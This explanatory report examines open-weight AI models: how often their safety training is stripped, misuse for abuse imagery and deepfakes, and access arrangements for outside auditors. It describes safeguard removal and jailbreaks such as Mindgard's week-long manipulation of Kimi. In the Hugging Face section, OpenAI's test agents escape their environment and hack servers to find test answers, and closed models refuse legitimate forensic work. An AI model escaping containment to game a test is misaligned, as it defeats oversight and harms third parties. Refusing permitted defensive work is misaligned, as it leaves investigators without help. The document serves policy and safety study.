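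Other counts use different search terms and are hard to reconcile. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports more than 6,500 models in July 2026 under three labels that mark a model as having lost its safeguards. But Casper (2025), in the November 2025 talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, had already counted about 7,000 using only two search words, and CBS News later found more than 8,000 using one. *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, a 2025 study of how people alter and redistribute open models, examined 8,608 repositories on the site. A search probably picks up some models that a count of labels misses, and uploaders label their work inconsistently. NPR's two figures, which show a tenfold rise, are the best guide to growth because they cover the same kind of model at two dates.

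### The Financial Times tests

In May 2026, Financial Times reporters removed the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes without specialist hardware, according to *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, The Irish Times' reprint of their article. The modified model answered questions that the original had refused. In tests that the Financial Times ran with Alice, modified models also responded to requests about biological weapons, malicious software and child exploitation.

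Like the fine-tuning experiments, these tests indicate that removal is cheap, and they suggest that it now takes less skill. They don't establish how much the answers would help an attacker. The article doesn't say whether anyone checked the answers for accuracy, and one of its examples, the lethal dose of a well-known poison, is the sort of fact found in toxicology handbooks. The editing itself probably did little damage to the quality of the answers, judging by Dombrowski and colleagues' results.

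Google replied that all open models face this problem and that it evaluates its own before release. Meta declined to comment, but a person close to the company said it assesses its open models' capabilities and withholds any that pose a catastrophic risk unless it finds a sufficient remedy. Meta's approach makes sense if someone is likely to remove a model's safeguards within hours of release. The maker of the removal software told the newspaper that he had stripped them from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release.

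He also claimed that people had used his software to make more than 3,500 models, which had been downloaded 13 million times. Nobody seems to have checked either number, and he has an interest in his software looking popular.

### From downloads to attackers

Even if the 13 million figure is accurate, it is a count of downloads, not people. One person may download several versions of a model to see which works best, and a server may download the same file every time it starts. The count can also understate use, since one download can serve many users and privately shared copies aren't included. The claimed total averages about 3,700 downloads per model and equals little more than four months of downloads of gpt-oss-120b alone.

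Most people who use models with their refusals removed probably aren't attackers. NPR found several people on the social network X who said they used them to write or draw pornography. Others are tired of models that refuse innocent questions. Security companies use the modified models to imitate criminals, and a researcher quoted by NPR suggested that police could use them to simulate terrorist attacks. Safety researchers need them too. Dombrowski and colleagues had to make models without refusals to measure what the safeguards were hiding, and anyone repeating that work could download one instead.

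The published record doesn't rule out either ten or 1,000 attackers among the people who made the 13 million downloads. There would be 1,000 if a million people made the downloads and one in 1,000 of them meant harm, but only ten if 100,000 people made them and one in 10,000 meant harm.

Another reason the number of modified models is a poor guide to risk is that an attacker needs only one good copy of the best model he can run, and another version of an older model gives him nothing new. The counts are better evidence of availability. They show that someone with no technical skill can get a model with its safety training already removed, as *Badllama 3* anticipated.

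### Images of abuse

The clearest record of harm concerns image models. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove child sexual abuse images from the internet, has tracked offenders' use of AI for several years. According to Casper's account of its findings, offenders still prefer open models for making these images because the models run offline on their own devices, where others have little opportunity to moderate or detect their use.

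The foundation's explanation points to private operation, the last of the five abilities that come with the weights. Removing a refusal might get an offender the same image from a hosted service once, but the provider could see the request, close the account and call the police. Keeping weights closed therefore makes the crime riskier for the offender but doesn't prevent it. NPR notes that people have made abuse images with closed models as well.

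In 2025, 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported on a collection of image models that users had fine-tuned to generate sexual content depicting particular people. Such a model is normally a general image generator with some extra training on pictures of one person. OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss suggested that adding a dangerous ability to a text model takes great effort and achieves little. Thousands of amateurs, however, have fine-tuned image models this way, because a model that can already draw people only needs training on one more face.

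ThreatCluster's *Hugging Face Hosts AI Models Enabling Non-Consensual Deepfakes* summarises press coverage of a report by the research group AI Forensics, which gives an idea of how people use image-editing models when nobody stops them. The group found that seven of nine popular editing models on Hugging Face complied with requests to undress women. Of the requests users had submitted, 73% were sexual, and 83% of those (about 61% of all requests) sought to undress someone. Nearly 7% of the sexual requests targeted minors. Of the Spaces the group audited, which are small web applications on Hugging Face's site, only 3% moderated their output in any way.

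The requests in that report went through web pages, where they can be recorded. There are no comparable figures for models on private computers. The 61% can't be used as an estimate for those models, since people who make such requests on a public page may differfrom those who install a model at home.

All this supports Kapoor and colleagues' judgement that open models add considerable risk where sexual images are concerned.

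### Taking a model off a website

Civitai hosted models of real people until pressure from payment companies led it to ban them. Users then uploaded more than 5,000 of these models to Hugging Face, which illustrates how hard it is to recall weights after release.

Hugging Face removed some sexual deepfake tools after journalists reported them. Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* found in June 2026 that many others remained, and that most of the uploaders named in its earlier investigation still seemed to have accounts.

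The company has treated text models in a similar way. Its rules forbid models designed to gain unauthorised access to systems or to generate malicious code. In early October 2026 it took down a modified GLM-5.3 that its uploader had advertised for cyberattacks, but Stokel-Walker found others still on the site, advertised in much the same way. Hugging Face didn't answer his questions about why it had removed only that one. A model that has only had its refusals removed is harder to judge under such a rule, because its maker can say that it wasn't designed for anything in particular. Andrew Arditi, whose research helped make it possible to remove refusals, told Stokel-Walker that he felt "a bit torn".

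Takedowns still stop opportunists, who cause most of the harm from a release in Commey's model. Alan Woodward, a computer security expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals can strip safeguards themselves, but he sees a difference between that and giving everyone a model with the safeguards already stripped.

### Harm from text models

For text models, the public evidence of misuse is mostly what people have said online. NPR reports that someone in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an uncensored model to research explosives for an attack on a building. On a criminal forum, a user who wanted AI to make scam calls got a recommendation for software that removes a model's safeguards. Neither report says that an attack or a fraud followed, and the chat room user may have been boasting.

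Samuel Hunter, a researcher at the Nebraska centre, worries more about the encouragement modified models give than the information they provide. In demonstrations, he has watched them respond enthusiastically to a plan to build a bomb, and he fears how this could affect someone with no other company. The fine-tuning experiments scored models on compliance and knowledge but not on encouragement, so a model that scored poorly on knowledge could still encourage a lonely person to act.

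Far more evidence exists about the misuse of closed models, because their providers can see it. Anthropic, for instance, disclosed in 2026 that people had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, and said that it had banned the accounts and reported them. Nobody can monitor open models this way, so comparing the number of known cases would make open models look safer than they are. But without that monitoring, nobody can say how much misuse the known cases leave out, and the lack of documented cases isn't evidence of hidden ones.

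Images are also easier to trace than instructions for an attack. An abusive image is itself the harm, and it circulates, so investigators can find it and sometimes work out how someone made it. Instructions do no harm until someone acts on them, and even then the evidence left by the attack may not show that a model helped plan it.

### How Hugging Face investigated the July 2026 break-in

By far the best-documented use of open weights in defence took place at Hugging Face. OpenAI had been testing how well its models could hack, in an environment that should have had no general access to the internet. Agents built on those models escaped and attacked Hugging Face's servers between 9 and 13 July, looking for answers to the test. These dates come from Forlini (2026), *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. OpenAI first said publicly that its models were responsible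 on 21 July.

By then Hugging Face had published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July. According to the disclosure, the intruder got in through the system that processes datasets, collected credentials and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend. The company's monitoring software, which uses language models to separate suspicious events from routine ones, detected the intrusion. Investigators then had to work through a log of more than 17,000 actions to reconstruct the order of events, list every credential the intruder had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. Most of the actions had failed, the company later reported, so the ones that mattered were hard to find.

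The investigators first tried leading models on commercial services, submitting real attack commands in bulk. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish investigating an attack from carrying one out. Hugging Face's second report, on 27 July, named the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable and said that they had refused much of the work. The team switched to GLM-5.2, which it ran on its own machines. The team says that using language models to read the log let it do in hours what would usually take days.

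OpenAI has confirmed that Hugging Face was already reconstructing the attack with open models when the two companies' teams made contact. Hugging Face estimated the time saved itself, and because it hosts open models, it has a business reason to tell this story. But it advised defenders only to have a capable model tested and ready on their own equipment before an incident, and it added that its experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

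The break-in is little evidence of how attackers use open weights, because the models involved were closed and the company that had trained them was running them itself. When Hugging Face wrote its first account, it didn't know whether the intruder was using a jailbroken hosted model or an open one with no restrictions. An ordinary criminal who tried Opus or Fable would have run into the same blocks as the investigators, and would have had the same reason to switch to GLM-5.2.

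### Whether the investigators needed the weights

Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2 as Z.AI had published it, and its account doesn't mention fine-tuning the model, reading its activations or computing gradients. Hugging Face needed a capable model that would do the work and a safe place to run it.

A hosted service could have met the first need, since GLM-5.2 was also available that way and would very likely have read the log without refusing. A closed provider could also have lifted its blocks for an investigator it had reason to trust. SC Media reports that by September 2026 a company had begun selling access to modified open models, including GLM-5.3, that don't refuse. Its co-founder says defenders need such models to reproduce what criminals do. Some security firms agree, while others prefer to fine-tune a model themselves. The service had no robust way to check its customers' identity when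 it opened, so attackers who lack the hardware for a large model could presumably rent one there too, though they would leave a record with the company.

Such a service exists only because Z.AI published the weights, so even a defender who never downloads a model may depend on someone else's ability to download it.

Being able to run the model somewhere safe is a stronger reason for having the weights. The log referred to credentials the intruder had stolen, and Hugging Face counts it as a benefit that none of them left its own systems. Sending them to an outside provider during the break-in would have added another place they could leak from, at least until the company had revoked them all. Independence from the provider also matters, because a defender who relies on a hosted model may discover its limits only during an emergency, as Hugging Face did.

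It is less clear that Hugging Face needed this particular release. GLM-5.2 came out on 16 June, about three weeks before the attack began. Without it, the investigators would have tried an older open model, and nobody has published a test of how well an older model would have handled the same log. GLM-5.2 may have saved them no time, or as much as the difference between days and hours of work. Smaller organisations might gain less, because they would first have to find the hardware to run the model.

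### How much refusal GLM-5.2 had to lose

SaferAI, a non-profit, tested the hosted version of GLM-5.2, with whatever safeguards the developer had put in place. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the model refused none of the tasks in offensive hacking or in areas of biology with both peaceful and harmful uses. Someone with the weights would therefore not have needed to remove any refusals for those tasks.

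This shows a limit of Dombrowski and colleagues' safety gap, which measures only how much more dangerous a model becomes when its safeguards are removed. A model that complies with every request from the start has a gap of zero, although it is more dangerous than an equally knowledgeable model that complies only after someone has modified it. A small gap can mean either that the safeguards are hard to remove or that the model had almost none.

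The US government's test results are more mixed. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) tested the model on 30 requests that each stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose, such as evading a common security defence. GLM-5.2 refused most of them. It kept refusing when testers used the most effective of 30 publicly known jailbreaks, which often made its answers less detailed. CAISI also gave it ten multi-step tasks that involved developing an exploit for a known software flaw. These tasks had no openly malicious framing, and the model never refused, although each could run to 300 turns. SaferAI's tasks were probably closer to this second kind.

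GLM-5.2's refusals therefore seem to depend on how a request sounds. Removing them would still help a novice who says outright what he wants, but it would do almost nothing for a skilled attacker who breaks his project into ordinary technical jobs, because the published model already does those jobs. The skilled attacker benefits from the release itself, and a tamper-resistant safeguard would make no difference to him unless Z.AI had also trained the model to refuse such work.

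Stricter refusals that were also harder to remove would have hindered defenders. The closed models refused Hugging Face's requests because reading an attack log involves much of the same material as planning an attack. If GLM-5.2 had refused as readily, the investigators could have edited the model to remove the refusals. If it had also resisted editing, they would have had to look for another model.

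CAISI also tested how well the model could write exploits. It reached 21.4% of the available goals, compared with 38.1% for Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and 57.2% for Mythos Preview. But CAISI tested the two Anthropic models with their outer safeguards switched off, and the public doesn't get them in that form. An attacker who wants to avoid the risk of being blocked has to use the weaker model.

Z.AI's next model, GLM-5.3, was stronger. In September 2026, according to Stokel-Walker, Anthropic found that it could exploit known flaws in web browsers in 12% of attempts, and that it complied with every harmful request in a separate set once its safeguards were gone. Anthropic sells a competing closed product. The browser flaws were already known, so users who had installed any available fixes would have been safe from them. Still, attackers running the model on their own machines can repeat an attempt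 as often as they like. If each attempt independently had a 12% chance of success, ten attempts would give about a 72% chance of at least one success.

The government's assessment is a defensive use of released weights. CAISI downloaded the model and ran it on its own cloud servers, without querying Z.AI. It could check the developer's published scores, and the developer couldn't learn what the tests contained or adjust the service during testing. The agency didn't test a copy with the refusals removed, so its safeguard results show the least that an attacker could get.

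### Talking a model round and editing its weights

An attacker can defeat an open model's refusals by controlling only the text it receives, though this can be slow. CBS News reports that Mindgard, a company that sells AI security services, got Moonshot's Kimi 2.6 to produce dangerous material on weapons, terrorism and cyberattacks by interfering with the model's standing instructions. The process took a week, including time spent having the unlocked model create a second, less restricted assistant. Mindgard told Moonshot what it had found but had received no reply by the time of the CBS report. By contrast, the Financial Times edited Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes. The models and aims were different, so the two times aren't strictly comparable, but they fit the finding by Che and colleagues that changing a model works better than prompting it.

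None of these accounts describes an attacker using an open model's gradients to find inputs that defeat a closed one. This is consistent with the recent experiments, in which such inputs seldom worked on another developer's models. The lack of such accounts is weak evidence, though, because providers have no record of a search run on the attacker's own machine.

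## Giving researchers deep access without publishing the weights

Hugging Face's investigators used the same GLM-5.2 file that any criminal could download. Nobody checks who downloads public weights or why. Tse and colleagues describe four groups of people who might misuse a leading model, and an open release reaches all of them: ordinary users who rely on ready-made bypass tools, skilled developers with one machine, professional teams that can fully retrain a model, and well-resourced actors who can match the staff and computers of the model's developer.

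Researchers and attackers therefore get the same abilities only because access is public. Under structured access, the developer keeps the weights and decides who may do what with them. In their 2024 paper on audits, Casper and colleagues describe what they call "de facto white-box" access, in which an outsider can run any process on the model but can't copy its weights. They say researchers could still use gradient-guided search, perturb activations, do interpretability work and fine-tune the model. Researchers would lose only their own copy of the weights, and the privacy and permanence it gives them. Most arrangements that developers offer or propose allow less than this.

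### Hosted research tools

A provider can let approved researchers run experiments on its servers and get back activations, gradients or finished results. The provider sees every request, can limit how many each person makes, and can refuse any it objects to. Such a system could also restore access to raw text completion, which worked best in AuditBench but which providers have withdrawn from ordinary customers. Outsiders usually can't get this kind of access to leading closed models, and Casper and colleagues describe designing a flexible, comprehensive and secure system for it as an open research problem.

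One difficulty is that activations can give the weights away. The toy model with three weights computes h = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Suppose a tool shows that inputs of 2 and 1 produce an activation of 2, and that inputs of 1 and 3 produce 3.5. Then

2w₁ + w₂ = 2
w₁ + 3w₂ = 3.5

and the only solution is w₁ = 0.5 and w₂ = 1, which are the weights the provider meant to keep. An activation computed from 10,000 inputs would take about 10,000 measurements, but a single long document could supply them, because the model repeats the calculation for every fragment of text. (Real layers also contain steps that aren't simple sums, which makes the job harder.) By contrast, Casper and colleagues think that handing over a small subset of the weights is unlikely to be a significant security risk. A rule that only forbids sharing weights would therefore miss some of the danger and prevent some harmless sharing. They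 suggest a procedure in which the developer can object to a particular request and have someone adjudicate.

A malicious user who got past the vetting could also do harm without reconstructing the weights. If he can change activations, he can suppress refusals and get answers the model would otherwise withhold. Access to gradients would also let him search directly for inputs that bypass the closed model's safeguards, instead of relying on attacks found on an open model to transfer. The provider would have a record of this search, which it wouldn't have if he worked on his own machine, and could use it to repair the model.

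Casper and colleagues also discuss a stricter design, in which the researcher gets complete access to a mock model and mock data, writes the experiment there, and submits the finished code to run on the real ones. An older open-weight model might serve as the mock. The provider can read the code before running it and return only a result, such as a probe's accuracy. This suits a researcher who already knows what to measure, but exploration is slow because each unexpected result means another submission.

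### Fine-tuning through a provider's service

A fine-tuning service lets customers change a model's weights, usually without letting them read its activations or gradients. The provider can inspect the training examples, test the modified model before the customer uses it, record what the customer asks it, and delete it.

These controls have failed before. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* cites an experiment in which researchers removed a closed model's refusals, and Tse and colleagues also list such services among the ways to override a hosted model's safeguards. MAIAM argues that the provider can detect the attack and revoke access, which nobody can do with a downloaded copy. Revocation stops further use, but the attacker keeps any answers already received.

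Hossain and colleagues found that even fine-tuning on harmless documents can weaken a model's refusals. The provider therefore has to test the fine-tuned model and filter its replies, as well as screen the training examples.

Those checks hinder safety researchers. A researcher who plants a harmful flaw in a model for an auditing game submits much the same examples as an attacker, so to tell them apart, the provider has to know who the researcher is and what the experiment is for. A self-service product isn't designed to establish that, and OpenAI is phasing out its own.

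### Auditors on the developer's premises

A developer that doesn't trust its software to contain an experiment can have auditors work on site. Casper and colleagues propose secure rooms at the developer's offices, where auditors would have unrestricted white-box access but couldn't carry the weights out. They compare this with the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to visit nuclear facilities. Auditors on site could also use the developer's training code. This would save them the work of finding good fine-tuning settings, which can take weeks or months and which someone with only the downloaded weights would have to repeat.

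An auditor might still leak what she learns, through carelessness or for money. Financial auditing deals with this risk through confidentiality training, non-disclosure clauses, contracts that define what auditors may handle, and American laws on conflicts of interest. Casper and colleagues argue that similar rules could reduce the risk to the level posed by the developer's own staff, who may be more dangerous because rival companies try to recruit them. They are less sure that a developer could enforce such rules as firmly on outside auditors as on employees without an outside legal structure.

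Attackers may also target auditors' own computers. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, disclosed in August that someone had stolen a key to its account for public models in March and used up a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers systematically probed its public systems and tried but failed to reach internal data through an entry point METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. Keeping equipment on the developer's premises reduces this danger but doesn't protect what auditors record elsewhere.

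### What Anthropic and OpenAI have granted

In September 2026 Anthropic promised to embed independent evaluators with employee-level access. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged the same on 12 September, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Both companies later signed a voluntary White House accord that includes outside assessment.

Anthropic began with METR, and its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started to receive employee-like access. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report, says that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Customer data, legally privileged information and the model's architecture remain off limits. The weights file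 would reveal much of the architecture, so METR probably can't read it, though it might still be able to use internal tools that report activations.

Anthropic gives evaluators three tiers of access, and METR has the highest. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, although Anthropic may redact confidential details. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

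OpenAI signed with four organisations, which it named on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research, which studies whether models work covertly against their developers, is sending six people for four months. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, they will have access to relevant code, datasets and training results with the model's written reasoning, and will be able to query checkpoints, which are copies saved partway through training. METR will sample checkpoints and read transcripts from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, gets six weeks with a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and may read their unedited reasoning. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says this access is not comparable to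 an employee's.

Under the terms published so far, those three organisations get black-box access to unusual models and many internal records. The terms don't guarantee them permission to read activations, compute gradients or change weights, though METR may run "elicitation experiments", which could include fine-tuning. Goodfire, the interpretability company, is the clear exception. Its researchers will analyse the internals of OpenAI's models with their own software. The findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but Goodfire will publish some. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, though he is glad OpenAI is getting the help.

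Researchers can answer some questions better with the records than with the weights. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the behaviour behind the break-in at Hugging Face, because it arose much earlier in development. Publishing the weights wouldn't have helped either, since a release normally contains only the finished model. Apollo adds that many risks depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every copy of a model in use, and the weights don't contain that information.

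### Releasing the weights in stages

A developer that intends to publish a model's weights can first give a few people access. In their framework, Tse and colleagues recommend this for models whose risk is tolerable only with extra precautions, and give GLM-5.3 as their example. Z.AI, which co-wrote the framework, first let vetted security partners evaluate the model in controlled settings. It then opened a hosted service more widely, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

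During the early stages, Z.AI could record what users did and suspend them. It could do neither once the weights were released, and people were soon advertising modified copies for cyberattacks. Staging a release gives defenders time, though in Commey's model a defender-first window helps only if they finish their work within it. Staging also gives evaluators a chance to find a reason not to publish. But if the weights are published, the model is vulnerable to every attack that works on other released models.

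With a gated download, the developer sends the weights only to approved people. Recipients get all five abilities, including private use, so the developer can check who they are but can't see what they do with the weights. A single leak also makes the weights public. If each of 20 recipients independently had a 1% chance of leaking the file in a year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 18%. With 200 recipients, it would be about 87%. Licence terms are a weak remedy. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) mentions allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes although the licence prohibited it.

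MAIAM would make these decisions for whole classes of models. It recommends open weights for educational models of deliberately limited ability. More capable models for research and business would require registration, with gated downloads or hosted access near the top of the range. Weights at or near the frontier would never be public, and vetted organisations would use those models through recorded channels. A model's class would be the highest indicated by any of four factors: its capability, its autonomy, the field it serves, and its intended use and safety record. MAIAM recommends that independent bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, define the classes, because nobody independently verifies developers' own classifications. Developers' standards also differ, and Özcan and colleagues point out that one developer can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous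 to release.

MAIAM puts safety and alignment research in its middle class, below the frontier, but also requires structured access for auditors and red-teamers (people who attack a model to test it) in the top class. A university group that wanted to study a frontier model would therefore have to qualify as an auditor or belong to a vetted organisation.

### One study under each arrangement

Suppose a university researcher wants to know whether a probe can detect sandbagging in a particular closed model. She has to record the model's activations both when it answers honestly and when it deliberately underperforms, then fit the probe to them. To test the probe, she fine-tunes a copy of the model to underperform unless the prompt contains a password. She wants to publish the probe and the fine-tuned copy so that others can try to refute her results.

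| Arrangement | Train the probe | Fine-tune the test model | Publish both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public weights | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the licence allows it |
| Hosted research tool | Yes, if it returns activations or fits the probe itself | Only if it also supports training | The probe, perhaps; others could use the test model only through the provider |
| Fine-tuning service | No | Yes, if her examples pass review | There is no probe, and the test model stays with the provider |
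| Secure room on site | Yes, if the contract covers activations | Yes, if it covers training | The developer reviews the probe; the test model stays inside |
| Gated download | Yes | Yes | The probe, if the terms allow it; the test model only to other approved users |
| Staged release | Not before the weights are public, unless she is chosen for early white-box access | The same | Yes, once the weights are public |

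The probe is a list of numbers, one for every activation in the layer, so publishing it would reveal a detail of the model's architecture. A developer that keeps its architecture secret might ask the researcher to withhold the probe, even though it does nothing without the model's activations. A low-rank update, which would let others recreate the test model from the original weights, reveals the same kind of detail.

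A researcher studying a closed model could do the study twice. She could first use an older open-weight model and publish everything, so that other researchers can check the method. She could then run the study on the closed model with whatever access she can get and report the result. Readers would have good reason to trust the method, but they would have to take her word, and the developer's, for the results on the closed model.

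### Choosing and checking the auditors

Critics can download and study public weights without permission, but under the 2026 agreements Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own examiners. OpenAI approves each Transluce employee who takes part and selects which staff Apollo may interview, though Apollo can suggest names. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal chat. Commercial ties raise a similar worry. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays for the evaluation work done by Accenture, a consultancy that already runs a joint business group with it.

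OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Its contract with Apollo bars it from withholding data merely because the data is unfavourable. Under its own contract, Transluce accepts no payment and will report which requests OpenAI declined. Transluce can also take disputes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive its unredacted findings. These terms make it harder for OpenAI to obstruct an evaluator quietly, but they don't help a critic it never invited. If regulators chose the auditors, companies would no longer control who is selected, but a critic would then need the regulator's approval.

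Small groups are at a disadvantage no matter who selects the researchers, because vetting takes staff and money, and few university teams can send people to an office in another country for six weeks. Foreign groups could also face export controls like those that briefly restricted access to two of Anthropic's models. Tse and colleagues count a wider pool of evaluators among the main benefits of open weights. Far more people could use hosted tools than a secure room, and a public inspectorate could recruit internationally, as the nuclear agency does. For now, researchers who have not been selected for access work mostly on older open models.

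Even an evaluator with good access may be unable to publish its evidence. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November 2026, METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Cotra objects in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI are too immature for outsiders to rely on an evaluator's private judgement.

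Anthropic answers that some of this information would help malicious actors or competitors, and that a trusted evaluator can at least publish reasoned conclusions. METR was also allowed to describe what kinds of evidence were missing. This arrangement is reasonable when the evidence clearly supports one interpretation. But METR says much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and in such cases a second group's reading would be most useful. A developer could let another approved team repeat the analysis on the same stored model, which would test the result without publishing the evidence.

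The provider can also end access by retiring the model, closing the service or declining to renew a contract, and a researcher halfway through a study has little recourse. Structured access is safer than a download because the provider can revoke it, so nobody can remove this weakness entirely. But a contract can set a fixed term and require the provider to preserve the model until the work is finished, and a law could stop a developer from dismissing an auditor for finding something embarrassing. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow their six-week pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, but they haven't settled its details, and OpenAI decides on any request for more access during the pilot.
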